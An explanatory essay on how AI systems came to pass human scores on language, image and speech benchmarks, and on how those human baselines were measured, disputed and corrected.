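Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions by hand. About 64 percent differed in grammar from the sentence containing the answer, but only 14 percent required information from several sentences. Their simple model found the right sentence 79 percent of the time but gave the exact answer only 40 percent, so most of the difficulty lay in choosing the right words within a sentence.

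Neural networks soon did much better. One from 2016 had an exact match score of about 65 percent, and one from 2017 scored about 71 percent. In January 2018 the Chinese company Alibaba claimed that its system was the first to outscore people. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an article on the company's news site Alizila, gives exact match scores of 82.44 for the system and 82.304 for people, a lead of about 14 questions on a test of roughly 10,000.

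The system's own paper, *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering* (Wang, Yan and Wu, 2018), more cautiously describes it as among the first to pass the human exact match score, and lists a Microsoft system with a slightly higher score of 82.6. The system still trailed people on F1, 88.6 to 91.2. Its F1 fell to 54.8 when misleading sentences created by other researchers were added to the paragraphs.

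Systems passed the human F1 score in September 2018, eight months after they passed the human exact-match score. The exact-match score is easier for a fine-tuned system to pass, probably because the system can learn from about 80,000 training examples how many words people usually include in an answer. The people who took the test did not practice on such examples.

In 2017, two published systems scored 78.8 and 78.9 on exact match, above the human score of 77.0 that Rajpurkar and colleagues first reported but below the human score of 82.3 that *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) was already using by November 2016. The 77.0 came from a slightly earlier version of the questions.

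### What pre-training changed

Alibaba's system already used some pre-training. Its reading-comprehension network took its representations of words partly from ELMo, a language model trained on ordinary text. Without ELMo, a single version of the system scored 2.4 points lower on exact match on the development questions.

BERT, which Google released in October 2018, relied almost entirely on pre-training. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15 percent of the tokens in their training text, hid most of those, and trained a transformer to predict the originals. The text contained about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. In a sentence such as "The ferry was late because of the ___ over the harbour", the words on both sides help to identify the missing one. The original text supplies the answer, so nobody has to label the data.

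To fine-tune BERT for a particular test, the researchers added one small output layer. For SQuAD, this layer only had to learn which word begins the answer and which word ends it. Fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on one of Google's AI processors. Seven copies of the larger model, combined, scored 87.4 on exact match and 93.2 on F1, above the human scores of 82.3 and 91.2. The copies had also been trained on another set of questions, which added only a few tenths of a point.

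The researchers also tested whether using the words on both sides of a given word mattered. They trained a smaller BERT to read only from left to right, and its F1 on SQuAD was 77.8. A version trained on the same data that used both sides scored 87.9. Little else differed between the two, so the gap is good evidence that using both sides helped.

Pre-training helped most on tests with few practice examples. In one test, systems judge whether a sentence follows from a short text, with only about 2,500 practice examples to learn from. They scored around 56 percent in early 2018, near the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 86.3 percent by mid-2019.

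However, BERT needed many training examples to score well. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) fine-tuned it on at most 500 examples for each of nine tasks, and its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Those nine tasks make up GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes some tasks with little training data, in order to reward systems whose knowledge of language carries over from one task to another. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether two questions mean the same thing.

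In one task, a system must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In one example, the first sentence reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The second is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." This is true, but the correct answer is that it does not follow, because the first sentence never mentions an accident. A system that answers from general knowledge would get this wrong.

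The best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch in 2018 to 83.9 on 24 May 2019. Nangia and Bowman put the score for crowdworkers at 87.1. By early July the best system had passed that with 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

Much of that last rise may have come from one small task, identifying what a pronoun refers to, which has fewer than 150 test questions. The leading system in May scored 65.1 percent on it, no better than always giving the most common answer. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best score rose to 90.4 percent. Since the task counts for one ninth of the average, this gain alone adds 2.8 points to it. The leading system in July beat people by only 1.3 points, so it would probably have stayed behind them without that gain.

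GLUE also has a set of expert-written sentence pairs that does not count towards the average. The pairs test harder features of language, such as double negatives. Systems that had passed the human average on GLUE scored 0.42 on these pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.80.

SuperGLUE, released in 2019, was meant to last longer than GLUE. It kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six more, leaving out any that a BERT-based system already did too well on. One of the new tasks is to identify causes and effects. Given "My body cast a shadow over the grass", a system must decide whether the cause was the sun rising or the grass being cut.

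The human average on SuperGLUE is 89.8. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020. Two systems were clearly above the human average on the leaderboard of 6 January 2021. A combination of DeBERTa models scored 90.3, and a system built on Google's T5 scored 90.2.

| Benchmark | Human score | First system score above it |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, exact match | 82.3 | January 2018 |
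| SQuAD, F1 | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 89.5 | March 2019 |
| GLUE, average | 87.1 | between late May and early July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE, average | 89.8 | December 2020 |

The combined DeBERTa system had a higher SuperGLUE average than people, but people still did better on five of the eight tasks. The system's overall lead came from one reading task in which each question can have several correct answers, where it scored 76.0 and people scored 66.9. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and the system 92.3.

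*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the SuperGLUE scores using the geometric mean, which gives more weight to a system's weak results. This put people ahead of DeBERTa, 88.7 to 87.6. The numbers match a calculation over ten sets of questions, including two that the official average leaves out. With only the eight official tasks, the same method would still put DeBERTa ahead, 89.9 to 89.1, so the choice of tasks changed the winner.

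### One model for every test

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the larger BERT. Users did not have to fine-tune it, which would have changed its parameters. They could put a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new question, and the model would continue the pattern. Researchers call this few-shot testing, or zero-shot if there are no examples.

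BERT's GLUE score was the average of scores from separate models, each fine-tuned for one task. A few-shot score measures how well a single model does a task when given only a few examples, which is closer to how most people now use language models.

Models scored much lower at first without fine-tuning. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested DeBERTa on SuperGLUE with a few examples in the prompt, where it averaged 69.6. The same model scores more than 20 points higher after fine-tuning. A chart that joined fine-tuned scores from 2020 to few-shot scores from 2021 could therefore show a fall in performance when only the test conditions had changed. Contextual AI, a company that updated a popular chart of benchmark scores in 2023, noted that curves became slightly less steep after the test conditions changed.

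Benchmarks also became harder. The table gives some of the main results on four that researchers have used mostly with general models.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3: about 44% (2020) | Gemini Ultra: 90% (2023) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Codex: 57% (2022) | Codex with written reasoning: 74% (2022) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4: about 39% (2023) | o1: about 78% (2024); GPT-6 Astra: 96% (2026) |
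| Humanity's Last Exam | o1: 8.0% (early 2025) | best on text-only questions: 61.4% (September 2026) |

MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 44 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent that the benchmark's makers estimated for specialists.

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average person who tried them. The tasks include following a chain of logical statements and keeping track of objects as people swap them. In 2023 Contextual AI said it was the only benchmark on its chart where models were still well behind people.

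GPQA has questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people with or working towards doctorates and designed so that non-specialists would struggle even with a search engine. Its Diamond set contains 198 of the most reliable questions. OpenAI's o1 got about 78 percent of them right in September 2024, compared with roughly 70 percent for specialists OpenAI recruited.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, or about eight wrong answers, so the benchmark is close to saturation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) had fitted a curve to the best scores up to December 2025, only eight data points, and estimated that scores would level off at 92 percent. OpenAI's figure is already above that estimate.

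Humanity's Last Exam consists of about 2,500 questions from specialists in more than 100 subjects. Its makers rejected questions that the leading models of 2024 could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low, and o1's 8.0 percent reflects that selection as much as o1's ability. The later score of 61.4 percent leaves out questions with images, so the two scores are not from quite the same test, but only about one question in seven has an image, which is too few to explain the gain. The makers did not publish a human score, so there is no date when systems passed one.

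### What prompts, reasoning and tools add

A general model's score depends heavily on its prompt. In 2022 Google researchers tested OpenAI's Codex on BIG-Bench Hard with two kinds of prompt. Codex scored 57 percent when it had to answer straight away, below the average person's 68 percent. It scored 74 percent, above the human average, when the examples in the prompt showed the reasoning step by step.

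Written reasoning helps because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. On a problem with several steps, it can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, much as a person does when working out long multiplication on paper.

Google announced in December 2023 that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, just above the 89.8 estimated for specialists. To get this score, Google had the model write 32 solutions to each question and took the most common answer if enough of them agreed. With the standard method of five examples and a direct answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7, below the 86.4 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 with five examples. Google's comparison with specialists was fair only if they also get many attempts, or if the reader cares about the best result regardless of how much computation it takes.

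OpenAI built long reasoning into o1 by rewarding the model during training when its reasoning led to correct answers. Later models work in a similar way, and users can often choose how long these models reason. The same model can therefore get different scores on the same test, depending on how much computing time the tester pays for.

Tools change the test further, because a model can use web search to look up facts and run code instead of doing arithmetic itself. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that Deep Research, a system with both tools, scored about 27 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. That was more than three times o1's score from a few weeks earlier, but the gain came partly from the tools and partly from a newer model. Search can also lead a system to a published copy of the questions, in which case its score would not measure research skill.

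Scores with tools are still legitimate. People use search engines and calculators at work, so a test that allows them may better predict useful performance. The problem comes when a chart compares a model that had tools with an earlier model or a group of people that did not.

### Developers' scores and independent runs

In the first period, a benchmark's organisers usually scored the entries. GLUE's organisers, like those of the ImageNet challenge, kept the test answers private and ran the scoring on their own server. The BERT team submitted each of its two models once. SuperGLUE's server scored DeBERTa in the same way.

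The answers to MMLU and GPQA are public, and developers generally score their own models. They choose the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of reasoning, and they decide which results to publish. The 96 percent for GPT-6 Astra is its developer's own figure. It may well be accurate, but other companies' scores may have been obtained under different conditions.

Independent organisations such as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, test many models themselves. Their scores are better for comparing models because the testing conditions are more alike. These scores are often lower than the developers' own, but this does not prove that a developer exaggerated, because an independent tester may use a simpler prompt or allow less reasoning. Independent testing cannot correct for contamination.

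Small choices in scoring can matter too. Contextual AI described leaderboards that supposedly reported the same results but ranked language models very differently. Many histories nevertheless mix their sources. Krakauer's curves, for example, combine developers' reports with outside evaluations. Mixing sources is reasonable for showing a broad trend over several years, since the gains are much larger than the usual differences in method, but it is not reliable enough to date when a system passed a human score by one or two points.

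### From crowdworkers to specialists

SuperGLUE was designed to include only tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do, and to exclude any that needed specialist knowledge. Systems that matched the human score therefore had little room to improve. On two of the eight tasks they had none, because people had answered every question correctly.

Benchmark makers therefore turned to questions that most people cannot answer, for which crowdworkers are no longer a useful comparison. Crowdworkers scored about 35 percent on MMLU, and GPT-3 beat that score in the benchmark's first results in 2020. No system passed the estimated score for specialists until December 2023, more than three years later, and then only with 32 attempts per question.

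This makes it hard to tell from comparisons with human scores whether progress sped up. A specialist's exam may be easier for a language model than an everyday task that people find trivial, because exams in science and law draw on facts that appear often in books and on websites, and models are trained on far more of these than any person has read. So even if models took no longer to pass specialists than to pass crowdworkers, progress may not have accelerated. New benchmarks also come out when models are already strong. GPT-4 could attempt GPQA on the day the benchmark was released, while SQuAD's first systems had to learn the task from its training examples.

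Following one benchmark over time avoids the change of comparison group, but whether progress sped up or slowed can still depend on the start date. On GPQA Diamond, the share of wrong answers fell from about 61 percent for GPT-4 to 22 percent for o1 and 4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4's score appeared in November 2023, ten months before o1's. Counting from that date, errors fell by about 71 percent a year up to o1 and 57 percent a year afterwards, so progress slowed. But GPT-4 had been available since March 2023, and counting from then lowers the earlier rate to about 49 percent a year, which means progress sped up after o1.

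## How people were tested, and what "human level" meant

The date when AI passed humans on a benchmark depends on the human score used, and researchers obtained those scores in very different ways. "Human level" therefore meant something different on each benchmark, and sometimes changed meaning from one paper to the next.

### Two annotators on ImageNet

Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people with a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The annotator scrolled through or searched the list and chose five categories. Untrained people do badly at this, mostly because they don't know that the right category exists, so both annotators practised first, one on 500 images and the other on 100. They averaged about an image a minute, though an unfamiliar dog or monkey could take several minutes.

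The first annotator then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1 percent wrong, compared with 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet on the same images. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a human lead that large only about twice in 100 tests. The second annotator labelled 258 images and got 12.0 percent wrong, roughly twice GoogLeNet's error rate on that sample. Practice probably explains much of the difference between the two people. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list, compared with about a quarter of the first's.

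Even for the first annotator, about 37 percent of errors came from confusing similar breeds or species and another 24 percent from not knowing that a category was available, so most were not failures of eyesight. GoogLeNet had more trouble with things that people see easily. About a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as the sunglasses on a standing person, and 13 percent involved photographs with a colour or contrast filter. None of the annotator's errors involved small or thin objects.

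Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images. Both were right on 174, only the first on 19, only the second on 6, and neither on 5. Counting only the images that both people got wrong, their combined error rate was 2.4 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for GoogLeNet on the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues call this combination an "optimistic" human, because it had up to ten guesses per image where GoogLeNet had five, and in practice someone would have to know which annotator to believe. Still, the two people mostly made different mistakes, so a pair who could confer might well have done better than either alone.

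### Five labellers and every valid answer

Allowing five guesses helps when a photograph shows several objects, but it also makes some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who recognises a turtle can list all five. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues allowed only one guess and accepted any label that fitted the picture. To find out which labels fitted, three of the researchers checked more than 180,000 answers that 72 models had given for about 40,000 images.

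Five of the study's authors then took the test. They prepared far more thoroughly than the earlier annotators had, training for about two months with immediate feedback on exercises in the groups they found hard, such as terriers and monkeys. They also wrote a guide with entries for 431 categories, and during the test they could look at 100 example pictures per category. Each labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the study's authors had earlier collected in much the same way. The median labeller needed 36 hours.

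On the original images, the five people scored 91.9, 94.7, 95.7, 96.2 and 97.3 percent. The best model scored 95.5, higher than two of them and lower than three. The researchers estimate that all five were 3 to 9 points above the systems of early 2015, when the first claims appeared that a system had passed people on ImageNet. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the best person and the best model about 4 times in 100. This is modest evidence of a real difference, since the researchers compared the model with the best of five people.

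People lost the most points on animals, especially dogs. All five got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the five scored between 97.0 and 99.1 percent, while the best model scored 95.0. People would have been further ahead if the list had included fewer dog breeds, so the overall result partly reflects which categories ImageNet's makers chose.

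Each of the five people also scored within about a point of their original result on the new images, while the best model fell from 95.5 to 89.6 percent. A comparison on the original images alone therefore overstates how well the model recognizes photographs in general, relative to people.

Five people are a small sample, and few volunteers would work as hard as authors who want a good result. Three of the five had also seen the test images and their labels while checking the models' answers, though they then avoided them for six months. The other two had not seen them, and both scored above the best model, one by only 0.2 points.

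### How the ImageNet date moves

The table gives the date when a system first passed each of the three human error rates from the first ImageNet experiment. The annotators labelled few images, so the fourth column gives a plausible range for each true error rate (a 95 percent interval, calculated from the number of errors). The system scores are from the challenge winners and Microsoft's February 2015 result.

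| Human error | Who | Images | Plausible range | First system below the human error | First system below the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0% | Second annotator | 258 | 8.6–16.5% | 2013 (11.7%) | 2014 (6.7%) |
| 5.1% | First annotator | 1,500 | 4.1–6.3% | February 2015 (4.94%) | late 2015 (3.6%) |
| 2.4% | Either of the two | 204 | 1.1–5.6% | 2017 (2.3%) | none by 2017 |

Systems passed the human score three, five or seven years after the first challenge in 2010, depending on whether that score is the second annotator's, the first annotator's or the pair's. At an image a minute, the second annotator had practised for less than two hours and the first for about eight. The pair's 2.4 percent error rate assumes a perfect referee choosing between their answers. If a system must be clearly better than the human score, instead of better by any margin, the first date comes a year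 later and the second some months later. The third no longer counts, because five errors in 204 images give only a rough estimate of the pair's true error rate.

The 2020 study used stricter scoring and better-trained people, which puts the date of human-level performance later still. Five years after the first claim, the best model still scored below three of the five labellers.

### Two tests of telephone transcribers

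To measure how many errors professional transcribers make in their ordinary work, Microsoft added the test calls, without comment, to the batch of recordings that an outside firm already transcribed each week, according to Xiong and colleagues. One person typed each transcript, and a second listened and corrected it. They were given the calls in the same form as Microsoft's system, in short pieces with only one side of the conversation.

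Saon and colleagues thought the resulting 5.9 percent for Switchboard looked high, and IBM ran its own test with Appen. This time the transcription firm knew about the experiment. It picked transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts, such as how to write half-finished words. Three people transcribed the calls independently, taking 12 to 14 times the length of the recording, and a fourth checked each transcript. The table shows their word error rates.

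| Transcriber | Switchboard, unchecked (%) | Switchboard, checked (%) | CallHome, unchecked (%) | CallHome, checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, first | 6.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| IBM, second | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| IBM, third | 5.7 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Microsoft | – | 5.9 | – | 11.3 |

IBM's published human error rates, 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome, are from the second transcriber, whom the researchers selected for making the fewest errors on this same test. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, list this selection among the differences between the two experiments. Both worked on Microsoft's system, so they had a stake in the comparison, but the point is fair. Still, the selection explains only a little of the gap, because the average of IBM's three checked transcripts is 5.3 percent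 on Switchboard and 7.4 percent on CallHome. The extra checking also explains little, because even IBM's worst unchecked transcript of CallHome had far fewer errors than Microsoft's checked one.

The large gap on CallHome more likely arose because IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, as Stolcke and Droppo learned from the IBM team. Friends and relatives use names and expressions that an outsider may understand only after several minutes. IBM's best transcriber also left out fewer words. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 for IBM's. But the two companies' tests differed in several ways, and neither company tested the effect of each difference separately.

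The rules for comparing transcripts also affect the error rates. Microsoft's researchers adjusted the format of the human transcripts by trial and error until they matched the reference more closely, and Stolcke and Droppo admit that this amounted to cheating in the humans' favour. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, scored the same transcripts again with their own rules, which among other things treat "don't" as one word instead of two. The human error rates were then 7.0 percent on Switchboard and 14.0 percent on CallHome, and the system's were 6.9 and 12.9 percent. The system was still slightly ahead, but the human score on Switchboard had changed by 1.1 points, far more than the 0.1-point margin on which Microsoft had claimed parity.

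Human transcripts can also help show whether a test favours machines. Most of the Switchboard speakers also appear in the training data, and Microsoft's system did worse on the four who do not, with an average error rate of 7.5 percent against 5.9 for the others. Stolcke and Droppo found nearly the same difference, 7.7 against 6.0 percent, for the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these speakers. The four may simply be harder to understand. This weakens the case that the overlap helped Microsoft's system, but four speakers are too few to rule it out.

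### What a transcriber's errors measure

Stolcke and Droppo also showed visitors at a speech-processing conference two transcripts of the same utterance, at least one of which contained an error, and asked which one a person had written. The visitors were right 188 times out of 353, or 53 percent, which is barely better than guessing.

Over thousands of words, though, people leave out more words than the system does. Mansfield and colleagues found that on CallHome people missed over 13 percent of conversational words such as "uh-huh" and "um". A transcriber who omits an "uh-huh" may well have heard it and decided it wasn't worth typing. The word error rate counts this the same as a misheard name, so part of the human score measures working habits instead of hearing.

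In early 2022 Faria and colleagues bought transcripts of the Switchboard calls from commercial services that use human transcribers and scored them against their own corrected reference. Two services had error rates of 4.3 percent, at $2.75 per minute, and 4.8 percent, at $1.25. A third, at $2.00, had 11.7 percent, and a "first draft" service at $0.79 had 13.0 percent. In all four, between 97.2 and 97.5 percent of the words the transcribers wrote were correct, so the large differences came mainly from words they left out. The two worst transcripts did not mark who was speaking, so the researchers had to merge the two sides of each call to score them, which may have added some errors.

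On the same corrected reference, IBM's research system had an error rate of 2.3 percent, lower than any of the human services. The linguist who corrected the reference could consult the services' transcripts, and any bias from this would have favoured the services. But IBM's system received the calls already cut into utterances, and the human services did not. The result is good evidence that the system beat the human transcription a customer could buy in 2022. It doesn't show that the system beat the most careful human transcribers, because nobody scored IBM's best transcriber from 2017 against the corrected reference.

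More listening would probably lower the human error rate further. Earlier work on similar calls found 9.6 percent disagreement between quick transcripts, more than twice the rate for careful ones. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that researchers could add transcribers or let them discuss difficult passages, and they ask how much human effort to allow. A company that wants to replace its transcribers should compare the software with their normal work, but finding out whether machines can recognize speech as well as people requires the best transcript that people can produce.

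### Radio clips and noisy speech in 2026

Two recent experiments reached opposite results, largely because they tested different people on different material. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*, Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues (2026) used a version of Whisper to transcribe about 172,000 hours of American religious radio for the Pew Research Center. To check its accuracy, they had people transcribe 599 short clips. Whisper's transcripts differed from the human ones on 5.14 percent of words. A second person independently transcribed 100 of the clips, and the two human transcripts differed on 2.57 percent of words.

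The researchers call the gap modest, but the software's rate was twice as high. The 2.57 percent is how often two people disagreed, not how often either was wrong. If their mistakes were independent and about equally common, each person would have been wrong on about 1.3 percent of words. The two rates come from different numbers of clips, however, and the 100 may have been easier or harder than the rest. The software's error rate was 3.87 percent on sermons and 7.55 percent on exchanges with callers. The researchers do not give separate human figures for each kind of programme, so it is unclear where people's advantage was greatest.

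People did worse than software in a listening test with background noise. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, played recordings of English sentences to 20 participants, who could pause and replay them. On the noisy recordings, where the speech ranged from slightly quieter than the noise to much louder, participants got 85.6 percent of the words right. Nvidia's Parakeet model scored 95.0 percent and a version of Whisper 94.1. On clean recordings, people scored 95.1 percent and the best systems 98.1.

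QuartzNet, a much smaller model than Parakeet or Whisper, scored 94.6 percent on clean speech, close to the human score, but only 58.2 percent in noise. The researchers attribute the success of the two larger models to training on large amounts of noisy speech and to built-in information about which words tend to follow one another.

The participants came from "diverse backgrounds", and the researchers do not describe them as professional transcribers. Each one transcribed only three noisy recordings, about 11 seconds long on average, so the human score rests on about 60 short transcripts. The sentences were largely unrelated, so listeners lacked the context they would have in a real conversation. The test supports the claim that the best software now transcribes noisy read sentences better than ordinary listeners do. It provides little evidence about how professionals would do, or about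 meetings where several people talk at once.

### Crowdworkers, votes and estimates

SQuAD's makers calculated the human score from answers they had already collected from crowdworkers, rather than recruiting a separate group to take the test. Each test question had at least three answers, and they treated the second as the human entry and the others as the reference answers. A system could match any of the answers, including the second, while the human entry had one fewer to match. This made the human score slightly too low in comparison.

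For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The systems had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples for some tasks, so Nangia and Bowman called their human score of 87.1 a conservative estimate. The crowdworkers still beat the best system of May 2019 on six of the nine tasks. The brief training matters most where the right answer depends on a convention, such as how similar two questions must be to count as duplicates. A system can learn the convention from its examples, but a crowdworker with 20 examples mostly has to guess it.

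Several of SuperGLUE's human scores are the majority votes of five crowdworkers on small samples of the test. Voting raises the score above what a typical worker would get alone. If each worker is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of the five is right 99.1 percent of the time. The true gain is smaller, because people tend to get the same confusing questions wrong. Still, a perfect human score on a SuperGLUE task does not mean that a typical person gets everything right. The small samples also make the scores uncertain. With 100 questions and a score of 90 percent, chance alone can move the result by about 6 points in either direction, far more than the margin by which DeBERTa passed people.

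MMLU's score of 89.8 percent for specialists was estimated rather than measured. For subjects with questions from real exams, the benchmark's makers used the 95th-percentile score among candidates, which is about 87 percent on the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made what they called an educated guess. The result represents an imaginary panel with a top candidate for each of the 57 subjects, so no single person could be expected to match it. When Google announced in 2023 that Gemini Ultra had passed this score by 0.2 points, it was comparing a measured score with an estimate that could easily be wrong by several points.

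On GPQA, specialists who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65 percent of the questions correctly, or 74 percent after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent, even though they could use the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. GPQA's Diamond subset contains questions that the specialists got right and most non-specialists got wrong. The specialists' scores on this subset are too high to be a fair baseline, because their answers helped decide which questions went in. OpenAI avoided this problem by recruiting other specialists for its comparison with o1.

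### The dispute over Chinese–English translation

The argument about what counts as human level was sharpest in translation, where there is no single correct answer. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched professional translators. Bilingual raters saw one sentence at a time and scored how well its translation conveyed the meaning of the original. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the machine and human translations.

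By this definition, a weak experiment makes parity easier to reach. If the test uses few sentences or careless raters, a real difference in quality may not be statistically significant. Microsoft's test was large by the standards of the field, but its raters judged sentences in isolation, without the surrounding article that a news reader would have.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied later that year with *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translations and human ones, of either single sentences or whole articles. On accuracy, the translators had no significant preference for single sentences but preferred the human versions of whole articles. On fluency, they preferred the human versions of both.

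Some translation errors can be seen only in context. If a system calls a government office the "transport bureau" in one sentence and the "traffic department" in the next, each sentence may be a good translation, but a reader of the article will think there are two offices. Chinese also often omits the subject of a sentence, so a translator into English must use earlier sentences to choose between "he", "she" and "it". A rater who sees only one sentence cannot tell whether the choice was right.

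Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) raised another objection in *Attaining the Unattainable?* About half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original Chinese and easier to turn back into English. On sentences first written in Chinese, raters scored the human translations higher than the machine's. Raters who were professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine versions than non-professionals did.

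Microsoft's system may well have matched professional translators on the test as designed, which used single sentences and mixed source texts. The replies show that it did not match them on whole articles. But they concern one system from 2018, so they don't establish how translation systems compare with people today.

### Criticism and the case for rough baselines

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding). They object that people often answered only a small part of a test while systems answered all of it, that some answer keys contain errors, and that papers say too little about who the people were and what they were paid. Low pay per question gives people a reason to hurry. Errors in the key can favour a fine-tuned system if it learned to repeat the same kinds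 of error from its training examples.

In chess, "superhuman" means better than the world champion, but in the language benchmarks it has usually meant better than crowdworkers, who may have been tired, badly paid or unsure what the question meant.

In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They recommend that researchers plan a human baseline as carefully as any other experiment with people, including whom the participants should represent, how many to recruit and whether they get the same instructions and tools as the model.

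Some of these demands now appear in reporting standards. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the testing conditions and any important differences between the human and AI tests. The ImageNet experiment of 2014 meets this standard fairly well, because its authors reported the participants' practice, the interface, the time per image and the sample sizes. Most of the later disputes about the experiment were possible only because they had published those details.

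Meeting every demand takes a lot of time and money. The five ImageNet labellers of 2020 needed two months of training and about 36 hours each for 2,000 images, and the researchers wrote that the scale of the task made it hard to recruit anyone but themselves. Specialists also cost far more than crowdworkers. If researchers could publish only human scores that met the highest standard, many benchmarks would have none, and readers would have no way to tell whether 70 percent is a good result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a developer without a human baseline to explain why one would not be suitable or feasible, and to give another point of comparison.

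A rough human baseline is good enough when the gap between people and systems is large. When GLUE launched in 2018, the best system was about 17 points below the score crowdworkers later achieved, and no plausible flaw in the human test could account for that. By July 2019 the best system was 1.3 points ahead, and the number of practice examples, the rule for combining answers and the choice of workers could each have reversed that lead. The baseline was therefore weak evidence that systems had overtaken people.

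## What happened when the tests were redone or corrected

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image recognition systems on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images for seven years. Choosing the designs that score best on those images can raise scores more than it improves recognition of other photographs. The simplest way to check whether this has happened is to give the same systems a new test.

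### A second ImageNet test set

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, known as ImageNetV2, and ran more than 60 existing systems on them. They copied ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The pictures came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and dated from about the same period. Crowdworkers looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked out the ones that showed a given category.

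Every system did worse on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of five publicly available versions.

| System | Original images (%) | New images (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
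| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

On the new photographs, the best system of 2018 fell from 96 to 90 percent in top-5 accuracy. That put it between the ImageNet winners of 2013 and 2014, a loss of about five years of progress. The usual human baseline is one annotator's error of 5.1 percent. If that annotator had done as well on the new photographs, the system, with an error of about 10 percent, would have been well behind. Nobody tested the annotator on them, but the five people who labelled both sets in 2020 scored within about a point of their original results on the new one.

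The order of the systems hardly changed, and the distance between old and new systems held up too. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original images and by 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the systems, accuracy on the new images was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the original images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If teams had mostly been fitting their systems to the old images, each point would have brought much less than that. A record curve drawn from the new images would be about 11 points lower, but it would climb at a similar rate. This is why the experiment casts more doubt on the level of the scores than on the trend.

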